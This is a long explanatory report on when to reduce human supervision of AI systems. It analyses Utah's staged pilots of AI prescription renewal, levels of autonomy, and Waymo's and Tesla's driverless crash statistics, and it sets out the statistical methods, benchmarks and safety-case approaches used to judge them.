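# Evidence for Reducing Human Supervision of AI in Driving, Medical Triage and Mental Health Care

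## What graduated autonomy is and what counts as evidence for it

Graduated autonomy means reducing human supervision of an AI system in stages, each conditional on evidence from the one before. Usually, a person first approves every action before it takes effect, later checks every action afterwards, and finally checks only a sample. Developers of driverless cars have worked in stages for years, and some health services now do something similar with systems that renew prescriptions. The question of when to reduce supervision also arises for software that judges how urgent a patient's case is or offers support to people in distress. A stage gate is the condition a system must meet before it moves to a stage with less supervision, and most of the argument in this field is about what that condition should be.

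### One prescription, three stages

Utah lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for state residents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure. Although the title calls it a draft, the office, the company and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed the agreement in October 2025.

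A patient who is about to run out of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, opens an account, verifies her identity through an outside company and photographs the pill bottle. The software reads her name, the drug and the dose from the photograph, then checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for more recent records. If the dose there differs, the case goes to a clinician. Otherwise the software asks her whether the drug is working, what side effects she has, what else she takes, and whether her health has changed or she has missed any blood tests. It applies clinical guidelines to her answers and either approves 30, 60 or 90 days of tablets or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

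For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each approval before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the prescription goes straight to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews each approval afterwards. After that, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

The doctor has less control over a mistake at each stage, though the patient may hardly notice the difference. In the first stage, the doctor can stop a bad renewal. In the second, the doctor can only discover it afterward, perhaps when the patient has already taken some of the tablets. In the third, reviewers never see most bad renewals. Suppose ten renewals in a month are wrong and the reviewers pick their sample at random. A 5% sample will miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. The third stage therefore depends heavily on what the reviewers learned in the first two, and on whatever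 pharmacists and patients report.

The agreement defines the stages by numbers of patients and lists things to measure, such as how often doctor and system agree. It sets no pass mark for any of them, so it is less clear what results would allow the pilot to move to the next stage. In April, when the pilot was still in its first phase, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the state's medical board that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety in that phase before the second could begin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy did set thresholds for a second pilot, with the company Legion and for psychiatric drugs only. Doctors must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

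### Less supervision, or wider limits

Removing the doctor's supervision is one way to increase a system's autonomy. A developer can also keep the supervision the same and let the system act in more situations. The conditions in which a system may act are its operating limits, called the "operational design domain" in driving. A driverless taxi might be allowed to drive only on certain streets, below a certain speed and in dry weather. Doctronic's limits include a list of nearly 200 drugs, none of them controlled substances, and its autonomy grows each time Utah adds a drug to the list.

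SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard reference from an association of engineers, treats these two dimensions as "orthogonal". Airport shuttles, for example, have run without drivers for decades, but on fixed tracks behind barriers, where very little can go wrong. A car that can handle open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build, even if it still needs a person ready to take over. There is therefore no single answer to which of the two is "more autonomous".

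Widening the limits also makes the existing evidence less applicable. Doctronic's list includes vitamin D, apixaban (a blood thinner) and flecainide (a drug for irregular heartbeat). A thousand correct renewals of vitamin D show that the photographs and identity checks work, but they provide very little evidence about whether the system asks a flecainide patient the right questions. Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, claim that validation in one combination of condition, setting and task provides minimal evidence for another. This claim, which they derive from a theoretical framework, seems about right for vitamin D and flecainide but too strong for similar drugs, such as two cholesterol drugs of the same class.

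If a developer removes the reviewing doctor and adds fifty drugs in the same month, and the rate of bad renewals then rises, nobody can tell which change caused the rise.

### What an autonomy level describes

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels by how the driving is split between the person and the system. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system handles either the steering or the speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. At both levels the driver watches the road and steps in when necessary. From Level 3 upwards the system does all of the driving while it is switched on. A Level 3 system may still require a person to take over, and that person must be ready. A Level 4 system handles its own failures, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder, but only within operating limits that no longer apply at Level 5.

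SAE International warns against reading these numbers as grades. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and no set of tests can confirm the assignment. If the driver of a Level 3 car falls asleep at the wheel, the definition still requires that person to take over. A prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it from the front seat, so the level does not show how much supervision a car currently gets. The safety engineer Philip Koopman concluded in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) that a Level 2 or Level 3 car that does only the minimum the definitions require is unlikely to be safe.

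Bitterman and colleagues proposed a comparable scale for medicine in 2020. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short summary from Harvard, describes it as a "risk-based model". A system's level depends on who monitors and responds to medical events, who is the backup, and how narrow a field and patient group the system serves. When the system only assists, the clinician makes the decision and is liable. At level 3, the clinician is the backup, and liability should depend on whether the system made the error or the clinician made it after stepping in. Bitterman and colleagues also wanted developers to test such systems as assistants before anyone evaluated them as autonomous.

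Later scales define their levels differently. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey of medical language models, a Level 3 system drafts orders and messages for a clinician to sign off. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, Level 3 is the first level at which the system acts on the patient. An implant robot follows a path that the dentist has approved, while the dentist watches and can interrupt. The dentist may stop paying attention, a risk that hardly arises in the same form when nothing happens without a signature. The label "Level 3" is therefore not enough to tell which arrangement a hospital has bought. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on robots in clinical care, sensibly recommends reporting separately what the machine can do, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who approves it, overrides it and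 is accountable for it.

A scale also doesn't settle what should move a system up it. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) argue that a clinical system must gain autonomy through accumulated evidence. They describe three steps: flagging problems, making recommendations and taking limited direct action. Moving up requires first "sufficient" and then "convincing" confirmation that the system is reliable. These conditions are uncontroversial, but a regulator who has to approve a system needs to know what to measure and how much of it.

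### The basic measures

Eight terms cover most of what people measure. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | In driving | In care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | A recorded event of a defined kind | A crash that injures someone | An emergency that a triage tool rates as routine |
| Exposure | The amount of activity in which an incident could have happened | Miles driven | Prescriptions renewed |
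| Incident rate | Incidents divided by exposure | 8 crashes in 3 million miles, or 2.7 per million | 2 harmful renewals in 1,000 |
| 95% confidence interval | A range from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples | 1.2 to 5.3 crashes per million miles | 0.2 to 7.2 harmful renewals per 1,000 |
| Comparator | The human or existing service against which one judges the system's rate | Human drivers on the same streets | Clinics that renew the same drugs |
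| Override | A human stopping, correcting or reversing the system's action | A test driver hits the brake | A doctor rewrites the advice before the patient sees it |
| Agreement rate | The share of the system's decisions that a human reviewer accepts | The share of proposed lane changes that a driver confirms | The share of renewals that a doctor would also have approved |
| Leading indicator | A measurable event that is more common than harm and probably precedes it | Hard braking | A pharmacist sends a renewal back to a doctor |

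Exposure is the term news reports most often leave out. If a fleet has 4 crashes over 1 million miles in its first year and 8 crashes over 3 million miles in its second, its crash rate falls by a third, from 4 per million miles to about 2.7, even though the number of crashes doubles. Treating that fall as a safety improvement assumes that the miles are alike. If the first million were in a city centre and the extra 2 million were on empty motorways, the fall might reflect only easier roads.

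A second caution is that so few crashes leave wide confidence intervals. The interval is about 1.1 to 10.2 crashes per million miles for the first year and about 1.2 to 5.3 for the second, so the two overlap almost completely. If the true risk per mile had not changed, chance would still produce an improvement at least this large about 35% of the time. With a hundred times as much data, 400 crashes in 100 million miles and then 800 in 300 million, the rates would be the same, but the intervals would narrow to 3.6–4.4 and 2.5–2.9, and chance would be a poor explanation for the fall.

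Overrides and agreement rates are attractive as evidence because a supervised system generates them quickly, whether or not anyone comes to harm. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes an AI system that takes the patient's history but may not give individual advice until a doctor has edited and authorised the proposed plan. Every edit is an override, whether it corrects a dose or softens a phrase, so a raw count mixes corrections of dangerous errors with trivial changes.

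Agreement has a similar weakness, since the figure depends on what the reviewer compares. In its proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic cited a study, co-written by its chief executive, of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Across those visits, the system and the clinician had the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases but matching treatment plans in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged that the system performed better in 36.1% of cases, so the system is not always wrong when it disagrees with a doctor. The two can also agree on a wrong diagnosis or treatment.

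### Where the views part

Some people would judge a system by its outcomes, comparing its rate of harm for a given amount of exposure with that of humans, as researchers do for driverless cars. Others expect serious harm to be too rare to wait for, so they ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Utah's pilots rely on agreement between the system and the doctors who review it. Advocates of clinical trials want a controlled comparison before patients depend on an unsupervised system. Some would deploy early where the existing service is poor; the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points to as many as 500,000 residents without adequate access to behavioural health care.

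One regulator can hold several of these positions at once, but the positions differ on four questions. The first is how much exposure is enough. If none of Doctronic's first 250 patients came to harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 80, according to the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb. That risk might be tolerable if the harm is a mild rash, but plainly not if it is a stroke.

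A falling override rate is a good sign if doctors correct the system mostly when it is about to hurt someone, but it gives a regulator almost no evidence about safety if they mostly correct its style or have grown used to clicking "approve".

People disagree more sharply about the choice of comparator than about the statistics. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objects that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses and check for side effects and new drug interactions. Doctronic replies, in effect, that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the system should have to see a patient's existing health record, given the information American clinicians routinely use for renewals. The AI system may look reckless compared with a careful reassessment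 but thorough compared with a hurried signature, and for some patients the realistic alternative is running out of medication.

Finally, the evidence depends on whether anyone can see the harm. A crash leaves a damaged car and usually a police report. The medical board worries about patients who stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years. These patients may never connect a later illness with a renewal that took a few minutes. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page noted that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. That is reassuring about sudden, obvious injuries, but we would expect no reports of slow ones after three months even if the system were unsafe.

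## Counting harms per mile: the evidence from driverless cars

The simplest argument for removing a human supervisor is that the system does less harm on its own than people do. If driverless cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the same streets, by more than chance could explain, then sending their passengers back to human drivers would probably injure more people. This argument doesn't require anyone to understand the software or predict how it will fail. A count of injuries includes those caused by failures that no engineer thought of, and outsiders can repeat the count.

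Counting harms per mile also keeps people from judging driverless cars by a few vivid crashes. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as its fleet expanded, while its crash rate per mile had fallen. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge driverless cars on data from millions of miles, not on "a single viral video".

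Waymo, the driverless taxi company that Alphabet owns, has by far the largest public record of this kind.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo calculates crash rates for its own cars and for human drivers, and most of the work is making the two rates measure the same thing.

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The crash data come from these reports, which are filed under a federal rule called the Standing General Order. Waymo sorts its reports by outcome: any alleged injury, an airbag that inflates in any vehicle, and a serious injury or death. For serious injuries and deaths, it requests the police report and counts the crash only if the officer recorded an incapacitating or fatal injury. All three categories cover people outside the Waymo car and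 include crashes regardless of who caused them. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records also omit untouched vehicles.

Waymo measures exposure using only "rider-only" miles, which are driven with no human driver in the car. No test driver could have prevented a crash on those miles, although remote staff can still advise the car in unusual situations.

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the same areas, for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. For this benchmark, Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the right one for a fleet that records only its own miles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes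 per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so 68 recorded crashes represent about 100 actual ones. Waymo adjusts the human rate of crashes with any injury to account for this, which raises the rate by nearly half. It doesn't adjust the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, for which it has no good estimate of underreporting.

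The other adjustment is for where the cars drive. Imagine a city where human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. If people do a quarter of their driving in the centre, the city's average is 3. A taxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving there should be compared with a benchmark of 5. Waymo makes this calculation with small map cells. It multiplies the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, then adds up the results.

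Many of these choices follow the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a set of recommendations for studies of this type. One recommendation is to report crashes per mile, because miles per crash can mislead. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, but going from 750,000 to 1 million, which adds the same 250,000 miles, cuts it by only a quarter.

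### The figures through June 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) announced the results on 24 September and had released nothing newer by late November. The table gives crashes per million miles, first for Waymo and then for the human benchmark.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious injury or death | Any reported injury | Airbag in any vehicle |
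|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 / 0.10 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 0.30 / 1.32 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 0.32 / 1.93 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 / 0.15 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 0.28 / 1.23 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 0.24 / 2.32 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 / 0.22 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 0.23 / 2.77 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.01 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 3.77 | 0.29 / 1.61 |

Overall, Waymo had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the benchmark, 82% fewer with any injury and 82% fewer with an airbag deployment. It had roughly 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had just over 1,000.

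The correction for unreported crashes increases Waymo's advantage, but without it the human any-injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The airbag figures need no correction and show the same 82% reduction. They are also harder to dispute, because it is clear whether an airbag inflated, while a minor injury such as a sore neck may not be reported.

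The results have also been stable. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes in March, when its data covered 170 million miles, and the same figure in June, at 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026). The June data include the March data, so the two figures are not independent. But the first half of 2026 added about 100 million miles, and the reduction would have shrunk if those miles had been much more dangerous than the earlier ones.

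### What three serious crashes can establish

Serious injuries are the most important outcome in the table and the rarest. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with serious injuries, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, whereas human drivers would have had about 58.

Three is a small number, and a fleet that averages six serious crashes over this distance could easily have had three by luck. Waymo's "exact Poisson" method finds the averages that are reasonably compatible with the count. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a steady average rate. If the true average is μ, the probability of three or fewer crashes is

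e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6)

The upper limit is 8.77, the value of μ at which this probability falls to 2.5%. At that value, the first factor is about 0.000155 and the bracket is about 160.6, so their product is 0.025. The lower limit is 0.62, the value of μ at which the probability of three *or more* crashes is 2.5%.

The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.62 to 8.77 crashes, or 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. Against 58 expected crashes, that is a reduction of 85% to 99%. Waymo calculates percentage reductions with a related method that also allows for chance variation in the human figure, but this makes almost no difference here because human drivers cover so many miles.

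This interval accounts only for chance. It does not account for an inaccurate benchmark or missing crashes, and Waymo records a case as "unknown" if it cannot obtain the police report. Still, six more serious crashes would leave Waymo's rate 84% below the benchmark. The benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the interval's upper limit to reach the true human rate. The comparison has real faults, but it is hard to see how they add up to an error that large.

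### Whether other data agree

The most useful check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, cases where a person was driving, and events that weren't crashes, such as a parking gate striking the car. That left 736 crashes from all companies. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police.

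Only 22% passed this test, even counting the "maybe" cases. Raw federal reports therefore cover mostly minor bumps, while police statistics cover more serious collisions, so comparing the two directly overstates the driverless crash rate by a factor of four or five.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met the criteria in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. If anything, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage, because it counts crashes that should be reported, and human drivers often don't report theirs.

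The two analyses use very different human benchmarks, especially in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury-crash rate there at 1.27 per million miles. Waymo's figure is 6.71, or about 4.6 without the correction for unreported crashes. Geography probably explains most of the gap, because the IIHS benchmark covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's reflects where its cars drive, including the densest parts of the city. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the serious crashes Waymo would expect from human drivers, so the choice of benchmark there affects the headline figure.

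One can test this by using the least favourable number from each source. Waymo's own injury counts are higher than those of Teoh and colleagues, who discarded the most minor cases. Even when those higher counts are compared with the lower IIHS benchmarks, Waymo's injury rate is below that of human drivers by 47% in San Francisco, 50% in Los Angeles, 58% in Phoenix and 63% in Austin. These figures are rough because the years don't match exactly. They suggest that Waymo has a lower injury rate than human drivers, though how much lower is quite uncertain.

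Teoh and colleagues did find two apparent exceptions. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes, and its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three. Neither exception appears in Waymo's newer data, which show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin and, across all areas, 9 cyclist injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65.

Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo have studied claims that other people made against Waymo's cars. In their first study, over 3.8 million miles, property damage claims were 76% lower than for human drivers and there were no injury claims. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, reports nine property damage claims and two injury claims from the second study,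 which covered 25.3 million miles. These were 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers. With only two injury claims, the same Poisson method shows that the reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. Compared with drivers of recent car models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the newness of Waymo's vehicles explains very little of the difference.

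Claims are also a closer, though still rough, measure of responsibility. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that insurers pay claims for many reasons other than responsibility.

Waymo's researchers have also broken down the reduction by type of crash, in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues covering 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the paper found 96% fewer intersection crashes, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. Through June 2026, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. Rear-end crashes fell much less, from an expected 169 to 88, and now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. This is roughly what one would expect, because Waymo's cars obey traffic lights but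 cannot stop other people from driving into them.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tested the pattern without using mileage and so could include other companies. Jang used a language model to classify the federal crash descriptions, then compared the mix of crash types with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half the share they do among human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was between a fifth and a little over half of the human share. This comparison cannot show that driverless cars crash less often, since a fleet could have an unusual mix of crashes and still have a high crash rate. But it does make Waymo's mileage figures or benchmarks a less likely explanation for the pattern in its results.

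### Objections to the comparison

Waymo wrote or helped write most of this evidence, which is an obvious objection to it. Waymo replies that the crash reports are public, that it publishes a list of the ones it counted, and that its methods have passed peer review. The IIHS result is more independent, but not completely. Teoh and colleagues took their mileage from Waymo, because no federal rule requires companies to report it, and Teoh and Kidd co-wrote the RAVE checklist with several Waymo researchers. Still, Waymo would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as that of ordinary human drivers, which seems very unlikely for a company that also files data on its rides with a California regulator.

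A more realistic worry is that companies will hide crashes. In 2023 a car from Cruise, a rival company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and NHTSA later found that Cruise had not fully reported the crash. A regulator that relies on crash counts needs a way to detect incomplete reporting and penalties for it. For serious crashes, the regulator can usually check a company's report against a police report.

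Excluding freeways from the benchmark is right for judging Waymo on city streets, though some readers object to it. Freeway driving produces fewer crashes per mile than city driving, so including it would lower the human rate and compare Waymo's city driving with human driving that is partly on freeways. Because of the exclusion, the results provide very little evidence about freeways, where Waymo says it has driven only limited miles so far. The results also don't cover snow, which is rare in all five areas.

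Differences in what counts as a crash mostly make Waymo's record look worse. In 41% of its reported crashes with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mph. NHTSA narrowed its reporting rule in June 2025 and now applies a damage threshold, so raw report counts that span that date will show a false improvement. Comparisons of injuries and airbag deployments are more reliable, because both have always been reportable.

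Blame is harder to measure, and Waymo avoids arguments about it by counting all crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often than into cars driven by humans, though the interval for that figure just includes no difference. The result doesn't support the suspicion that Waymo's cars brake abruptly and cause others to hit them, which would make such crashes unusually common.

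Teoh and colleagues also judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. That finding deserves some caution because the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle. The language model, working from the descriptions, classified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. The same slant may mislead human readers. Using the contact data instead, Jang found that driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. For human drivers as a group, the two numbers are necessarily equal, since every rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle.

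Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). An empty car has no occupants to injure, and Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human-driven crashes injure someone. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply because it shows that the cars do have fewer hard collisions.

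Empty miles also add traffic. If half of Waymo's miles were empty everywhere it operates, each mile with a passenger would require two miles of driving, and the injury-crash rate per passenger mile would double to about 1.3 per million. That would still be 64% below the human benchmark.

Waymo's cars have not driven enough miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, and a fleet just as dangerous would have had none about a third of the time. Waymo accepts that it can't yet make a separate claim about deaths, which would take far more miles than a claim about injuries, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries. It also cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every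 crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation is encouraging, but it covers only crashes that human drivers get into, and a driverless car might kill people in other ways.

A crash count also leaves out dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody, such as driving past a stopped school bus. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it may still be less safe than a careful driver, whom some people would consider the fairer comparison.

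The most important limitation for graduated autonomy is that a company can collect driverless miles only after it has removed the driver. In 2020 Waymo drove about 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix, where human drivers would have had roughly 0.14 injury crashes over the same distance, so a perfect record that year would have been almost no evidence of safety. Waymo says it uses other methods to decide whether a version is ready, then checks those decisions against crash data afterwards. Crash rates can therefore justify continuing without a driver, and perhaps expanding to similar streets, but not the initial decision to remove the driver.

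### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla is much closer to that early stage. It began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car, and started removing the monitors in January 2026. Like Waymo, it must report crashes to NHTSA, but its published running mileage totals lack Waymo's breakdown by area, which a local benchmark requires. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody can know how often cars from companies other than Waymo crash.

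For a long time the crash reports were not much help either, because Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the descriptions confidential. In 2026 it released the descriptions of 17 crashes, and Electrek found that a monitor had been present in every one. The average speed was 5.9 mph, according to EVwire, and in several cases another road user had hit a stationary Tesla.

Before that release, Fortune (2026) compared Tesla's 14 robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles with two benchmarks for human drivers. People would be expected to have about 4 crashes over that distance based on Tesla's own figure for minor collisions, or 1.6 based on an NHTSA figure, so the robotaxis appeared to crash four or eight times as often. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) pointed out that the NHTSA figure covers only crashes reported to the police. If the IIHS share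 of 22% applied to Tesla, about 3 of the 14 crashes would belong in that comparison, and chance could easily explain the difference between 3 crashes and an expected 1.6. The true share may be higher because the reporting threshold rose just as the service began, but the "eight times" figure is not credible. These cars also had monitors on board, so the figures describe a supervised service.

Tesla's claims for its unsupervised cars are no more informative. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports the company's July statement. Tesla's driverless cars had by then appeared in several federal crash reports, so the claim depends on what "notable" means. If it means a serious injury, a fleet as dangerous as Austin's human drivers would have had about a 94% chance of no such incidents in 380,000 miles, based on Waymo's benchmark.

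*特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) cites Tesla's quarterly results, which put its driverless total at nearly 3.2 million kilometres, or about 2 million miles, by the end of September. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crash reports over the same period, including three crashes in which a remote operator was driving. The 24 reports amount to about 12 per million miles, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 18. Jang's insurance paper matched 648 Waymo crash reports to 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million. Tesla's cars seem to have more crash reports per mile than Waymo's, though the cities, periods and reporting rules differ.

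Injuries are a better guide, but there are hardly any. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that led to hospital treatment. It is probably the one in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later reported seeking medical care. If that was the only injury crash, Tesla's rate is about 0.5 per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 2.8. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25, which would make Tesla safer than human drivers. The IIHS benchmark for the same city is 1.42, which would leave the question open. Waymo's own advantage holds under either benchmark. Tesla's record is so short that the conclusion depends on which benchmark is used, and without mileage by area, nobody outside the company can work out which one better matches the streets where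 its cars drive.

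## Safety cases and leading indicators

Crash counts can't justify the initial decision to remove the safety driver, so many safety engineers want companies to make an argument for each reduction in supervision beforehand and keep testing that argument once the cars are on the road.

### Why counts arrive too late

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, describe a "cyclic dependency". Developers can only establish how safe a system is by deploying it at large scale, but they can't justify doing that while its safety is so uncertain.

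Even extensive testing can miss many rare hazards. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer with 10 million miles of road tests, 100 million miles of recorded road data and 10 billion miles of simulation that draws on the recordings. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of never appearing in the recordings, and a simulation is unlikely to include something that nobody has recorded or imagined. If there were 50 different hazards, each this rare, about 18 would be missing from the recordings. The fleet would meet one of those 18 roughly every 5.4 million miles, a distance Waymo's fleet covers in about ten days at its early 2026 pace.

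Waiting for outcomes also means waiting for people to get hurt.

### How a safety case works

To build a safety case, the developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the main claim to be that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. A good safety case also lists defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might not support the claim. The developer must answer each one or admit that it remains unresolved.

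In this short, invented safety case, a company's main claim is that 40 cars can carry passengers in one district, Northside, without a safety driver and without unreasonable risk. The claim covers only dry evenings and streets with speed limits up to 25 mph. The company defines "unreasonable" as more injury crashes per mile than attentive human drivers have on the same streets. It argues that the main claim is true if the five claims below are true, because they cover every serious hazard its engineers identified.

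| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt | What would refute it after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cars avoid collisions as well as an attentive person | 2 million supervised miles; 3,000 simulated conflicts | Simulated pedestrians may be too predictable | More than 3 near misses with pedestrians per 10,000 miles |
| The cars obey the rules that protect people | Correct stops for all 60 school buses met in testing | Sixty is a small number | One illegal pass of a stopped school bus |
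| A car that crashes or breaks down doesn't make things worse | Engineers caused faults on a test track | The car may not detect a person underneath it | Any movement after a collision before remote staff check the cameras |
| The cars stay within their operating limits | Tests of the map boundary and weather sensors | Fog can form within minutes | A car carries on for five minutes in fog |
| The company learns of its failures quickly | Drills; a phone line for police and schools | Staff may dismiss complaints | A serious complaint goes unread for a day |

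The doubt about school buses is justified because, by the rule of three, 60 correct stops out of 60 are compatible with a failure rate as high as 5%. The company might still launch, but it should monitor every encounter with a school bus and decide in advance what it will do if a car fails to stop.

### UL 4600 and safety performance indicators

UL 4600, which Koopman helped write, is a standard for evaluating autonomous products, first published in 2020. It is built around the safety case and doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. Its term for measurements like those in the last column is "safety performance indicators".

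A safety performance indicator is tied to a specific claim in the safety case. Unlike a change in an ordinary metric, a bad result requires the company to act, because it can no longer rely on that claim. Some indicators count harm itself, such as injuries. Others are leading indicators, such as near misses, which the aviation industry already investigates without waiting for an accident.

Leading indicators can reveal a fault much sooner than injury counts because they occur more often. Suppose a fleet has one injury crash and 200 near misses per million miles, and then a fault doubles both rates. Over the next 100,000 miles, the company would expect about 40 near misses instead of 20, which is hard to overlook. It would expect 0.2 injury crashes instead of 0.1, and would probably see none. But near misses and injuries may have different causes. A software change that makes the cars brake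 earlier could halve the near misses without preventing the rare failure that kills someone.

### What Waymo checks before a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it approves a new version of its software. Several concern how the cars drive. Waymo simulates conflicts started by other road users and compares its software with a benchmark, such as a model of a sober, attentive driver. It predicts crash rates by severity and compares them with human rates. It also assesses compliance with traffic rules, stops that block traffic, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and performance in situations that could cause severe injuries.

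The other criteria mostly concern the company's own work: hazard analysis, cybersecurity, checking that the software meets its requirements, rating bugs by their worst plausible outcome, tracking unresolved risks, and monitoring cars in service.

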